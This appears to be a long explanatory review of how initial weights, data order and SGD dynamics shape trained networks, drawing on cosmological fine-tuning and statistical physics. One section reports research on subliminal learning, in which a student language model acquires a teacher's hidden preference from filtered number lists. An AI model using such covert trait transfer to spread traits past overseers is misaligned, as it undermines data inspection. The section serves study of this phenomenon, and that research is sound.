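Word frequencies identified the model about as well when only the data order differed as when the initial weights differed too. Data order therefore seems to affect a model's choice of words more than the initial weights do. The Transformer also detected a change of step size or weight decay more easily than a new draw of initial weights.

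An accuracy of 39.9% is low for a single text, but if the errors split evenly between the other two models, a majority vote over 1,000 texts would almost always pick the right one. The ranking of causes is less certain, since each row comes from only one set of three models. The paper's error margins come from splitting the texts in different ways, so they don't measure how much the accuracy would change with three new models.

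In a second experiment, Suzuki and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion tokens and tested the Transformer classifier at six points, from 10 billion tokens onwards. The classifier's accuracy fell as the models' training progressed, whether the models differed only in initial weights or only in data order. This supports the view that training gradually erases the traces of both. The researchers still doubt that these traces would vanish completely in practice.

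Further training can also give models new distinguishing traits. Three copies of one model, each trained on the same instruction-following examples in a different order, were recognisable 40.3% of the time. For three separately pretrained models given those examples in the same order, the figure was 40.8%.

### Subliminal learning

Text from a model can also pass on the model's traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one model (the student) acquires a preference from another (the teacher) by training on data that never mentions it. A typical experiment has five steps:

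1. Give the teacher a preference, for example by instructing it that it is obsessed with cats.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Discard every answer that isn't a plain list of numbers in the required format.
4. Train the student on the remaining lists. The student is a fresh copy of the model that the teacher came from.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

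The student often names the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" It lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and the openly available Qwen2.5-7B among the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the numbers carry the preference through accidental connections in the network, with no meaningful link between, say, cats and the number nine. As evidence, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. They conclude that teacher and student must share their initial weights, because only a student with the same accidental connections could learn the preference from the numbers.

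### The theorem about a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that share a start. Suppose both models begin at weights θ_0, and the teacher takes one small step to lower a loss L_T, for example one that falls as the model becomes more likely to name cats. The step is

d = −η_T ∇L_T(θ_0)

where η_T is the teacher's step size. The student then takes one small step of its own, with step size η, to match the teacher's outputs on inputs that need have nothing to do with cats. For a squared error, the argument runs as follows:

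1. Because the teacher's step is small, its outputs on these inputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight at θ_0.
2. The student's error is therefore ½‖Jd‖², and one step of gradient descent moves its weights by Δ = ηJᵀJd.
3. The dot product of the two movements is d · Δ = η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's direction.
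4. Since d points downhill on L_T, the student's own value of L_T changes by about −(η/η_T)‖Jd‖². It falls or stays the same, although the student saw no examples of the teacher's task.

A network with three weights shows why it matters that teacher and student start from the same weights. Its hidden weight a feeds two outputs, ua for the task and va for something unrelated, and training changes only a. Teacher and student both start with a = 1, u = 1 and v = −2. Training the teacher to raise its task output from 1 to 1.5 moves a to 1.5, which also moves the unrelated output from −2 to −3. A student trained to match only the unrelated output must also move a to 1.5, so its task output rises to 1.5 too. If the student had started with v = 2 and the same a and u, it would have to move a to −1.5 to output −3, and its task output would fall to −1.5.

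The same thing happens in small image classifiers. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits with its ordinary outputs, and has a few extra outputs that are left out of its training. A student trained only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise learns to recognise digits too. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that this transfer required the student and teacher to start from the same initial weights. They also extended the analysis to many training steps, where part of the student's movement still helps but the rest can help or hurt.

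The theorem's guarantee holds only near the shared starting weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that students with six extra outputs to copy came close to their teachers' accuracy, but did worse once the teacher had moved so far from the shared start that the straight-line approximation failed. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect or prove that a student with a different start must fail. In the three-weight example, a student that started with v = −1 would have learned to raise its task output too.

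### Attempts to transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists mostly failed to transfer a preference from one model to a different one. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar failure with an ability. A Qwen teacher counted letters with 97.6% accuracy, but a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A control student, trained on the answers of an ordinary Qwen model, scored 9.3%.

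Such failures are hard to interpret because two public models usually differ in architecture, training data and data order as well as initial weights. The "shared start" in these experiments is a pretrained model, so a student that shares it has both the same initial random weights and the same pretraining history as its teacher.

Transfer between models does not always fail, either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

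### Varying one part of the history at a time

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, applied the crossed design to this problem. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with a billion, in versions that share only some parts of their training history. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, and trained students on 10,000 number lists from each teacher. Control students trained on lists from the same model without the preference.

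Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did for the same pair of models and the same animal. The last column shows how far the median successful student exceeded its own control.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
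| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo:** the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights, not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes (18% of runs) and between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture (14%). Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, contrary to Hadley and Gultepe's conclusion, although it is much weaker without a fully shared history.

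The percentages are less suitable for comparing rows, because the rows contain different mixtures of runs. Dogs transferred more easily than other animals in Pythia, and they make up 55% of the runs in the second row but only 25% in the fourth. Some rows also cover 56 training settings for the student and others 30. More settings meant more controls, which made it harder to beat them all. For dogs alone, the success rate was 28% with a shared data order and 14% with nothing shared, whereas in the table the rate is higher with nothing shared.

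Tang and colleagues therefore also compared conditions at matching student settings, using all the runs, not just the successful ones. For dogs, sharing initial weights but not data order gave about 7 points more transfer than sharing neither. Sharing only the data order made no clear difference. This is good evidence that the initial random weights have some effect on a trained Pythia model that persists even when the data order changes. Similarly, an earlier test found a faint trace of the initial token preferences in small trained Transformers. But using the same trained model for both roles gave about 45 points more transfer than sharing neither, so the initial weights alone explain only a small part of that advantage.

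In OLMo, the estimates suggest that a shared training corpus helps at least as much as shared initial weights. But the differences among the three conditions without an identical model weren't statistically significant. They are based on one animal, and only three pairs of models shared a corpus without sharing weights.

### A repeat run and a faulty control

Researchers who cross initial weights with data order often leave out the condition in which both stay the same and the model is trained again. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original initial weights, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32, which changes how the hardware groups and rounds its sums. Transfer between the original and the repeat was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights and different data orders. Transfer was stronger in same-model pairs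 because they had the same finished weights, which even a faithful repeat of the training run didn't reproduce closely enough.

Tang and colleagues needed new models because some of the published ones were mislabelled. PolyPythias includes a set of "weight-seed" models that supposedly differ from the original only in their initial weights. They found that these models did begin with different weights, but that after the first step their weights exactly matched the original's, as if they had been reset. They confirmed this by checking entries in the embedding table that the training text never uses. Only weight decay changes these entries, and it shrinks them without changing their direction. In the finished models, they still pointed the same way as the original's. Any study that used these models to isolate the effect of the initial weights has to be reconsidered. The three ordinary seeds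 that Tang and colleagues checked did start from different weights.

### When the student sees probabilities

In a second set of experiments, the student generated the training text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, every student in the Pythia comparison ended with a stronger preference than its control, regardless of what it shared with its teacher. Using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

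The student could learn the preference more easily because the teacher's probabilities included those for the animal's name, even where the text never mentioned it. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced transfer, leaving almost none from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary imitation of the teacher's stated preference, in which case it would not show that the initial weights are irrelevant.

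The number lists may also be more meaningful than they look. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that kept only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, with no connection between one number and the next. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within a single model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. If different models trained on similar text link the same numbers with the same animals, some of the signal could pass between them even if their weights share no chance features. Tang and colleagues haven't tested that explanation directly.

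A shared start is not enough to produce strong transfer either. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Pythia checkpoints from different points in pretraining, starting the teacher and student from the same checkpoint each time. With early checkpoints, the teacher learned its preference almost perfectly but the student acquired little of it. Transfer rose sharply only later in pretraining. Because the two models always started from identical weights, the amount of transfer depended on what pretraining had done to those weights.

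## Fine-tuning arguments and attractors in physics and in training

Suppose two explanations of a network's behaviour both fit the facts. One depends on unusual initial weights, and the other on training dynamics that produce the same behaviour from almost any start. Most people would prefer the second. The same choice arises in explaining the early universe, and cosmologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this preference is justified.

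The usual case for the preference is the fine-tuning argument, which has nothing to do with fine-tuning a pretrained model. It has four premises:

1. The outcome occurs only if the system starts within a narrow range of states.
2. By some measure (a rule for how much each range of starts counts), that range is very small.
3. A start that rare needs an explanation.
4. Dynamics that lead to the outcome from most starts explain it better than a rare start does.

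If all four hold, there is reason to look for such dynamics even when the existing theory fits every observation.

### Flatness, the horizon and inflation

Space is almost exactly flat on the largest scales, so the angles of even an enormous triangle add up to almost exactly 180 degrees. According to general relativity, this requires the average density of the universe to be very close to a critical value, so the ratio of the actual density to the critical one, written Ω, must be very close to 1.

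In the big-bang model of the 1970s, any departure from flatness grows. Azhar and Loeb (2019), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, calculate that the departure, measured as |Ω − 1|/Ω, grows in proportion to time for roughly the first 31,000 years and in proportion to time^(2/3) after that. Measurements put it below about 0.003 today. For it to be that small now, it must have been below about 10^−52 when the universe was 10^−34 seconds old. Cosmologists call this the flatness problem.

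The horizon problem concerns the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has travelled freely since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Its temperature is the same in every direction to about one part in 100,000. Yet in the big-bang model, light had not had time to travel between most of the regions that released this radiation. McCoy (2015), in *Does inflation solve the hot big bang model's fine-tuning problems?*, estimates that the sky divides into about 100,000 patches that could not have influenced one another before the radiation was released. In this model, the patches must therefore have started out alike.

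In 1981 Alan Guth proposed inflation, a very brief early period of exponential expansion, to solve both problems. The density stays nearly constant during inflation, so each time the universe grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), its departure from flatness shrinks by a factor of e². Sixty of these steps, which cosmologists call e-folds, shrink it by a factor of about 10^52. The region visible today could also have grown from a patch small enough for light to cross. Because inflation drives the universe towards flatness from a wide range of starting conditions, cosmologists often describe flatness as an attractor.

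### Liouville's theorem

Strictly speaking, a system that obeys the equations of conservative mechanics cannot have an attractor. In the simplest case, its position q and momentum p change as

dq/dt = ∂E/∂p

dp/dt = −∂E/∂q

where E is the energy. Imagine a cloud of possible states in phase space, the space of all positions and momenta. The relative rate at which its volume grows is the sum of how fast the motion stretches it along q and along p:

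∂²E/∂q∂p − ∂²E/∂p∂q = 0

The volume therefore never changes, a result known as Liouville's theorem. The cloud can narrow in one direction only by stretching in another. *w = −1 as an Attractor* (2016) gives the example of a set of pendulums, where the spread of velocities widens if the spread of positions narrows.

The standard models of inflation obey these equations too. Remmen and Carroll (2013), in *Attractor solutions in scalar-field cosmology*, explain why they nevertheless seem to have attractors. A field φ drives the expansion, and cosmologists usually plot φ against its rate of change. In that plot, histories from many different starting points converge on the same curves. But the momentum in Liouville's theorem is the rate of change multiplied by a³, where the scale factor a tracks the size of the universe. If a doubles while the gap between two histories' rates of change falls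 to an eighth, the gap between their momenta stays the same. When Remmen and Carroll plotted a history using the momentum instead, the apparent attractor disappeared.

They still think the usual plot can be physically meaningful, because the field and its rate of change are arguably the quantities one could observe. But the convergence exists only in those variables, so it can't show that most starting points lead to the same outcome unless there is also a reason to count starting points in those variables.

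### Which universes are rare

Carroll (2014), in *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?*, argues that flat universes are not rare. A departure from flatness of 10^−52 is improbable only if equal ranges of departure are equally likely, and nothing in the physics supports that assumption. Carroll instead uses a measure on whole histories of the universe that Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart derived from the equations of motion. Among perfectly uniform universes, this measure becomes infinite near flatness, so almost all of them are flat.

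The share of starting conditions that are nearly flat depends heavily on the measure. Let x, between 0 and 1, be the initial departure from flatness. If equal ranges of x have equal weight, starting conditions with x below 0.001 make up 0.1% of the total. If they are instead weighted by 1/x², those with x above 0.001 have a combined weight of 999, while those below it have infinite weight.

Carroll concludes from the same approach that the smoothness of the early universe, by contrast, really was fine-tuned. Carroll extends the measure to universes with small ripples in density and finds that it gives no size of ripple more weight than another. Of the histories that were smooth when the microwave background formed, only a minute fraction were also smooth much earlier. Most had large early ripples that died away.

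Inflation cannot remove this tuning by itself. Because the motion conserves the measure, the share of histories with a given feature at late times doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Inflation also needs a special start, a patch already smooth over a distance greater than light could typically cross in one expansion time. Carroll still finds inflation attractive because that patch could have been extremely small. At the highest density that physicists can sensibly discuss, the region visible today would have been about a centimetre across without inflation, but could have been about 10^−33 centimetres across with it.

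McCoy doubts that any such measure can settle the matter. The total measure over all universes is infinite, so the fractions depend on how physicists handle the infinity. Carroll keeps only the flat universes, while Gibbons and Neil Turok used the same measure and discarded them. It is also unclear which possible universes to include, and with only one universe to observe, nobody can check the probabilities.

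McCoy argues that a theory can solve a fine-tuning problem even if it has special initial conditions or introduces new ones, as long as it makes the puzzling outcome more likely. Without a well-defined probability, though, it is unclear whether inflation does this. Inflation does solve the flatness problem if the problem is that flatness was unstable, but McCoy sees no convincing argument that instability is a fault in a theory of the universe.

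### Explanatory depth

The big-bang model can already explain flatness by assuming a sufficiently flat start. Azhar and Loeb argue that what it lacks is depth. For an explanation with one adjustable parameter, they define the degree of fine-tuning G and the depth D as

G = log₁₀(allowed range of the parameter / range that gives the outcome)

D = 1/(1 + G)

With several parameters, the depth D is 1 divided by the product of all the (1 + G) terms. If Ω could have started anywhere up to 10, the big-bang model has a G of about 53 and a depth of about 0.02. By the same formula, 30 e-folds of inflation raise the depth to only about 0.04, and 61 raise it to 0.99.

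These figures give equal weight to equal ranges of Ω, an assumption Carroll rejects. Azhar and Loeb acknowledge that they chose this measure largely for convenience. Depth also depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. In another of their examples, a simple formula explained the average properties of random data. Although the formula was correct in both cases, its depth fell from 0.578 with 100 data points to 0.222 with ten million, because the larger sample fixed the averages more precisely and left less room for the formula's parameter to vary.

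Wolf and Thébault (2026), in *Explanatory Depth in Primordial Cosmology*, agree that an explanation is better if it would survive a change in the initial conditions, but they avoid quantifying this. They add that it should also survive a change in the dynamics. Their main example is a rival to inflation in which the universe contracts slowly and then bounces. Like inflation, the contraction makes the universe flat and smooth from a wide range of initial conditions. But theorists have to make very specific changes to the law of gravity to turn contraction into expansion without creating instabilities, which moves the fine-tuning from the initial conditions to the dynamics.

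Inflation needs less of this tuning, but Wolf and Thébault find it weaker on a third count, because its explanation of the small ripples that grew into galaxies depends on assumptions about physics at length scales where current theories break down. They don't conclude that either theory is better, since researchers can reasonably disagree about which weakness matters most.

### The measure in training

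None of these authors discusses neural networks, so applying the argument to training is an extrapolation, and each premise needs checking again.

The premise about a measure is much easier to satisfy. A designer chose the distribution of the initial weights, so the total probability is 1 and it is clear which starting weights to include. Researchers can also train networks from hundreds of random seeds and count how often each outcome occurs. McCoy's objections to cosmological probabilities therefore don't apply.

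The choice of distribution still matters, because initial weights that are typical under one distribution can be practically impossible under another. For a million weights drawn from a bell curve, the sum of their squares varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.14% of its average. Making the scale 10% larger raises the average sum by 21%, so a typical draw at the old scale is more than 100 standard deviations from the new average.

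Rarity also depends on whether one counts subnetworks or whole networks. Lottery tickets are small subnetworks whose initial values happen to suit training. If one subnetwork in a million were a lottery ticket, a large network with ten million independent subnetworks would have a 99.995% chance of containing at least one. Real subnetworks overlap, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how a rare kind of subnetwork could appear in nearly every random initialization of a large network.

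A fine-tuning argument must also define the outcome. Carroll points out that any single state has zero measure, so the argument must specify which states count as the same. For networks, this again requires deciding when two networks are alike. Within the settings tested, the bracket-judging Transformers needed no special start to reach high accuracy on familiar strings, but far fewer followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

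When training starts from rare initial weights, we often already know how those weights arose. For example, meta-learned initial weights would almost never come up in an ordinary random draw, but a long search over thousands of tasks produced them.

### Real attractors and flat directions

Gradient flow changes the weights θ according to dθ/dt = −∇L, where L is the loss. Applying the calculation behind Liouville's theorem to a small cloud of networks with volume V gives

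(1/V) dV/dt = −tr H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr H is the sum of its curvatures in all directions. No law keeps this sum at zero. Wherever it is positive, the cloud shrinks, so training can have real attractors.

Friction has the same effect in mechanics. In a comment on a blog post about attractors, Carroll explains that a pendulum settles down only if it has friction, which conservative mechanics excludes, and that a description with friction leaves out other parts of the system. A description of training also leaves out part of the physical system. Liouville's theorem still applies to the whole computer, including its heat, but nobody counts the heat as part of the network.

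A cloud can also expand before it shrinks. In the one-weight network with valleys at −1 and +1, the curvature is 3x² − 1, which is negative between about −0.58 and 0.58, so nearby runs move apart in that region. Two runs that start at 0.01 and 0.02 are 0.26 apart after 4 units of time, which is 26 times their original gap. After 10 units, both are close to +1 and less than 0.00001 apart. Runs that start at −0.01 and 0.01 end in different valleys.

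Training can shrink the volume of a set of starting points without erasing all the differences between them. With the loss x²/2 and a second weight y that doesn't affect the loss, a square of starting points collapses towards a line and its area tends to zero, but each point keeps its initial y. Weight decay of strength λ adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so flat directions contract too.

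Whether training runs converge can depend on the choice of variables, much as it does in inflation. In the earlier classifier with a single training example, two runs that start with different values of w₂ converge in the direction of their weight vectors, but the gap in w₂ never closes. Comparing directions makes sense for a classifier because the labels depend only on direction. A user who needs the numerical output would still see a difference between the runs on some inputs.

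### Initial weights that preserve the signal

Deep networks provide a clear case of a start that has to be special for training to work at all. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs with a mean square of m, and the weights are independent random numbers with standard deviation s. The neuron's weighted sum then has a mean square of ns²m. A ReLU neuron replaces negative sums with zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies it by

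ns²/2

The signal keeps its size only if s = √(2/n), the scale Kaiming He and colleagues recommended in 2015. In layers of equal width, the gradients passed back through the network during training grow or shrink by the same factor.

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio derived the earlier rule by assuming that neurons behave almost linearly. For layers of equal width, it gives s = √(1/n). With ReLU neurons, the signal then shrinks by a factor of √2 at each layer, or a factor of about 33,000 over 30 layers.

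Small errors in the scale also compound from layer to layer. If s is 10% too large, the signal grows 117-fold over 50 layers, and if s is 10% too small, it shrinks to about 1/194. Keeping the signal within a factor of ten of its original size requires a scale within about 5% of the right value. If designers could have chosen any scale up to twice that value, Azhar and Loeb's formula gives this requirement an explanatory depth of 0.43, compared with 0.76 for a five-layer network. The scale does need tuning, but far less than the 53 orders of magnitude in the flatness problem.

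Only the scale of the initial weights has to be chosen carefully. Each neuron in a wide layer sums many randomly weighted inputs, so nearly every draw at the right scale preserves the signal. This case supports the claim that the choice of distribution matters, but not the claim that the particular draw does.

Batch normalisation plays a similar role to inflation in cosmology. It resets the size of the signal at each normalised layer, so training works from many more initial scales. But a larger initial scale in such a layer makes each SGD step less effective, as in the ResNet-9 classifiers of Das and colleagues. Normalisation therefore partly replaces a requirement on the initial scale with one on the step size.

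### Tuned step sizes

The step size itself may need fine-tuning. Near a minimum, a gradient step of size ε multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature h by 1 − εh. If ε is larger than 2/h, the displacement grows with each step. If ε is very small, training takes too long to progress along the flatter directions.

Suppose the steepest direction has a curvature of 1 and the flattest has a curvature of 1/10,000. Training is stable only for step sizes below 2. To reduce the error in the flattest direction to about a third of its initial value in 100,000 steps, the step size must be at least 0.1, so the usable step sizes span a factor of 20. With 10,000 steps, the usable range shrinks to between 1 and 2, and with 5,000, no step size works. A designer with less compute therefore has to tune the dynamics more finely.

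Recipes that make the initial scale unimportant can depend on this tuning. In the ResNet-9 experiment, SGD was sensitive to the initial scale unless it used larger steps, weight decay or both. The standard tuned recipe removed this sensitivity but became unstable with small batches. By Wolf and Thébault's criteria, an explanation of the good accuracy based on that recipe is deep with respect to the initial conditions but less deep with respect to the dynamics.

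The dynamics may also explain only part of the outcome. In a riddled basin, they can explain why many runs approach an attractor, but which runs do so depends on tiny details of their starting points. An outcome could also be common because it is typical of the weight settings that fit the data, rather than because of the dynamics.

### Recipes selected for robustness

Engineers try many combinations of network, initial scale, optimiser and step size, and usually keep those that work from most seeds. Some of the robustness of modern training therefore comes from this selection rather than from a general property of gradient descent.

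Suppose engineers try 1,000 recipes, of which 100 are reliable, succeeding with 95% of seeds, and 900 succeed with half of them. They test each recipe with five seeds and keep it only if all five runs succeed. About 77 of the reliable recipes pass, along with about 28 of the others. The share of reliable recipes rises from 10% of the original set to 73% of those kept. Someone who saw only the surviving recipes would greatly overestimate the share of all recipes that are reliable.

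Cosmologists have a similar freedom to choose among models. *Effective field theories as a novel probe of fine-tuning of cosmic inflation* (2019) describes a comparison of 74 single-field models of inflation with satellite data, which favoured 15 of them. Those 15 fit the data partly because researchers had so many models to choose from. Engineers can more easily test whether a successful training recipe is robust, because they can run it again with new seeds.

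Engineers choose which recipes to use, but a good recipe's robustness is still real, because its dynamics make a new run likely to succeed. But engineers can select only for what they measure, which is mostly loss and accuracy on familiar data. A recipe can look robust by those measures and still produce models that differ sharply on another task, as the small Qwen copies did on exam questions.

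## Why equilibrium physics does not describe training

Pollen grains in still water jitter at random. Eventually, their spread depends on the temperature and the forces acting on them, not on where they started. SGD also combines a steady pull with random jitter. If training worked like the pollen, the loss and the strength of the noise would determine how likely each set of final weights is, and the initial weights would not matter.

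### The Gibbs distribution

Physicists call the settled spread in such a system the Gibbs distribution. For weights θ with loss L it is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T)

where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. To derive it for a single weight, imagine many runs training side by side, with p(θ) as their density. The slope carries runs downhill, which creates a flow of −L′(θ)p(θ) past the point θ. Noise spreads runs from crowded regions to emptier ones, which adds a flow of −Tp′(θ). The total current is

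J = −L′(θ)p(θ) − Tp′(θ)

Once the distribution of runs stops changing, the current J must be the same everywhere, or runs would accumulate somewhere. *Lecture notes* (2026) adds that J must be zero if the fluctuations are bounded, because no current can then arrive from infinitely far away. Setting J to zero gives p′/p = −L′/T, which the Gibbs distribution solves. With many weights, the gradient replaces the derivative, and the current is again zero everywhere.

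In the one-weight network, the valleys at −1 and +1 are equally deep and equally wide, so the Gibbs distribution puts half the runs in each, wherever they started.

The derivation makes four main assumptions:

- The noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point.
- The rule stays fixed, including the step size, the batch size and the loss.
- The loss confines the weights, so that the total probability is finite.
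- Training lasts long enough for the spread to settle.

It also treats the steps as infinitely small. Ordinary training can break every one of these assumptions.

### How SGD noise differs from heat

Suppose a step of size η advances time by η, and the slopes from single examples have variance c. A batch of B examples then adds noise of variance η²c/B to the weight at each step. Noise at temperature T would add 2Tη in the same time, so

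T = ηc/(2B)

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews work that uses this kind of relation, in which the temperature is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. But a single temperature makes sense only if c is the same for every weight and at every point.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the training noise in small image classifiers and found that its strength varied greatly between directions in weight space. Only 0.3% to 2% of the independent directions received more than a negligible amount. The distribution of noise across directions hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end.

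In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) also found that the noise in training has the opposite effect to the one equilibrium physics predicts. At a fixed temperature, weights should vary more in directions where the loss is flatter, and doubling the width of a valley should quadruple their variance. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the variance instead fell by a factor of about 16 when the width doubled. Feng and Tu propose that each batch has its own loss surface with its own minimum, and that these surfaces pull on the weights only weakly in flat directions, so the noise there is weak too. Their theory correctly predicts that the variance falls, but only by a factor of four.

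Their measurements covered only ten passes through the data, and they estimate that the weights need longer than that to settle. The variances therefore show how far the weights moved during those passes, and may not describe a stationary distribution. Even so, uniform noise couldn't explain the result, because over a short time it would spread the weights equally in every direction.

Noise that varies with a weight's value changes the long-run distribution, even when there is only one weight. Suppose the loss is flat between two walls, and the noise variance is twice as large in the left half as in the right. The weight leaves noisier regions faster, and its long-run probability density is inversely proportional to the variance. It therefore spends two-thirds of its time in the right half, whereas the Gibbs distribution predicts equal time in both.

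### A steady current in a two-weight network

The distribution of training runs can stay constant while individual runs keep circulating. Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, each hold 100 people. Every minute, ten people walk from A to B, ten from B to C and ten from C to A. The number in each room never changes, so the distribution is stationary, but nobody walks the other way.

*Contrarian Majority Dynamics* (2026), a study of how opinions spread, distinguishes stationarity from equilibrium. A system is stationary if the total flow into each state equals the total flow out. It is in equilibrium only if the flows between every pair of states also cancel, a condition physicists call detailed balance.

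SGD noise can produce such a current even in a simple bowl-shaped loss. Take ½(θ₁² + 3θ₂²), which has curvatures of 1 and 3. The matrix H holds these curvatures, and the matrix D describes the noise:

H = [[1, 0], [0, 3]]

D = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

Both weights receive noise of strength 1, but a random push that raises one tends to raise the other. Let Σ hold the variances and covariance of the weights. The slope reduces Σ at the rate HΣ + ΣH, while the noise increases it at the rate 2D, so the spread settles when

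HΣ + ΣH = 2D

Solving this one entry at a time gives

- 2Σ₁₁ = 2, so the variance of θ₁ is 1
- 6Σ₂₂ = 2, so the variance of θ₂ is 1/3
- 4Σ₁₂ = 1, so the covariance is 0.25

The Gibbs distribution at T = 1 has the same two variances but a covariance of zero. The average loss is 1 in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference from the loss alone.

The current vanishes only if HΣ equals D. Here the difference is

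HΣ − D = [[0, −0.25], [0.25, 0]]

Swapping the rows and columns of this matrix reverses its signs, so it describes a rotation. Probability flows clockwise around the minimum, and the average flow completes a circuit in about 13 units of time. Individual runs are too noisy for the circulation to be visible in them.

Unequal noise does not always leave a circulating force, although Chaudhari and Soatto state that it does. Suppose the noise matrix D equalled the curvature matrix H, with strengths of 1 and 3 in two uncorrelated directions. Both variances would then be 1, and HΣ would equal D, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. The weights would not follow the Gibbs distribution for this loss, but no current would flow. Huang and Deng report that SGD noise is often strongest in the steepest directions. Such alignment would weaken the currents, though they add that it can be a poor approximation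 in practice.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation in a real network by training a small digit classifier for 100,000 passes through the data. After discarding the first 1,000 passes, they found low-frequency movements in the weights and correlations that lasted much longer than random motion would produce. They interpret these as signs of closed loops. But a slow drift in one direction would also produce both, and Feng and Tu observed such a drift in their own digit classifier. The experiment shows that the weights did not simply jitter around a minimum, but it is weaker evidence that they moved in closed loops.

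### Circulation does not preserve the start

The two-weight network never reaches equilibrium, but the effect of its initial weights still decays exponentially. If two runs start from different weights and receive identical noise, the noise cancels when we subtract one run from the other, so the gap in θ₁ shrinks as e^(−t) and the gap in θ₂ as e^(−3t). In the time the current takes to complete one circuit, the gap in θ₁ falls to about two millionths of its original size.

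Training can also satisfy detailed balance without reaching equilibrium. In the network with two loss valleys, uniform noise satisfies detailed balance, but if the noise is weak, a run can stay in the first valley it enters for longer than any practical training time.

Broken detailed balance therefore changes where training ends, but it doesn't by itself give the initial weights any lasting influence. The initial weights still affect the result if training stops before it reaches a stationary state, or if it could reach more than one such state.

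### Slow escape over barriers

In the network with two valleys, the loss at the ridge is 1/4 higher than at the bottom of either valley. Under weak uniform noise, the average time to cross from one valley to the other is approximately

τ = (2π/√(h_min · h_ridge)) · exp(ΔL/T)

Here ΔL is the barrier height. The curvature h_min at the bottom is 2, and the curvature h_ridge at the ridge is 1 in magnitude.

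| Temperature | Average time to cross |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 98,000 |
| 0.01 | 320 billion |

A run of 100,000 steps of size 0.01 lasts for 1,000 units of time. Differences within one valley disappear in a few units, whatever the temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, a typical run crosses the ridge once or twice, so its initial valley is a poor predictor of its final one. At 0.025, only about 1% of runs cross, so the initial weight almost always determines the final valley.

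The temperature is inversely proportional to the batch size, so doubling the batch size is enough to move from the second row of the table to the third. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama found the same kind of dependence in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020), using a more realistic model of SGD noise in which the noise strength depends on the curvature. The number of steps needed to escape grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the step size.

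Other models of the noise predict much faster escape. Huang and Deng describe work by Mori and colleagues on the mean-square loss, where the strength of the noise changes with the loss. The escape rate then depends on the barrier in the logarithm of the loss and varies as a power of the step size instead of exponentially. If SGD noise includes occasional very large jumps, the width of a valley matters more than its depth. Researchers still dispute whether SGD noise includes such jumps.

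Training a large network may not require crossing barriers. Huang and Deng also review evidence that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions, even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier. A run could then move from one solution to another without climbing a barrier, but it might have to travel a long way along nearly flat directions.

### Flat directions

Over a run, the influence of the initial weights in a direction of curvature h is multiplied by exp(−hΣη), where Ση is the sum of the step sizes. If Ση is 1,000, nothing measurable remains of that influence in a direction with curvature 1, but 90% remains in a direction with curvature 0.0001. A run can therefore be stationary in steep directions while the weights are still close to their initial values in flat ones.

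If the curvature is exactly zero, a weight's motion depends on the kind of noise. The idle weight y in the two-valley example receives no SGD noise, so without weight decay it keeps its initial value. Uniform noise would make y wander without limit. In either case y has no Gibbs distribution to settle into, because giving equal probability to every value on an infinite line makes the total infinite.

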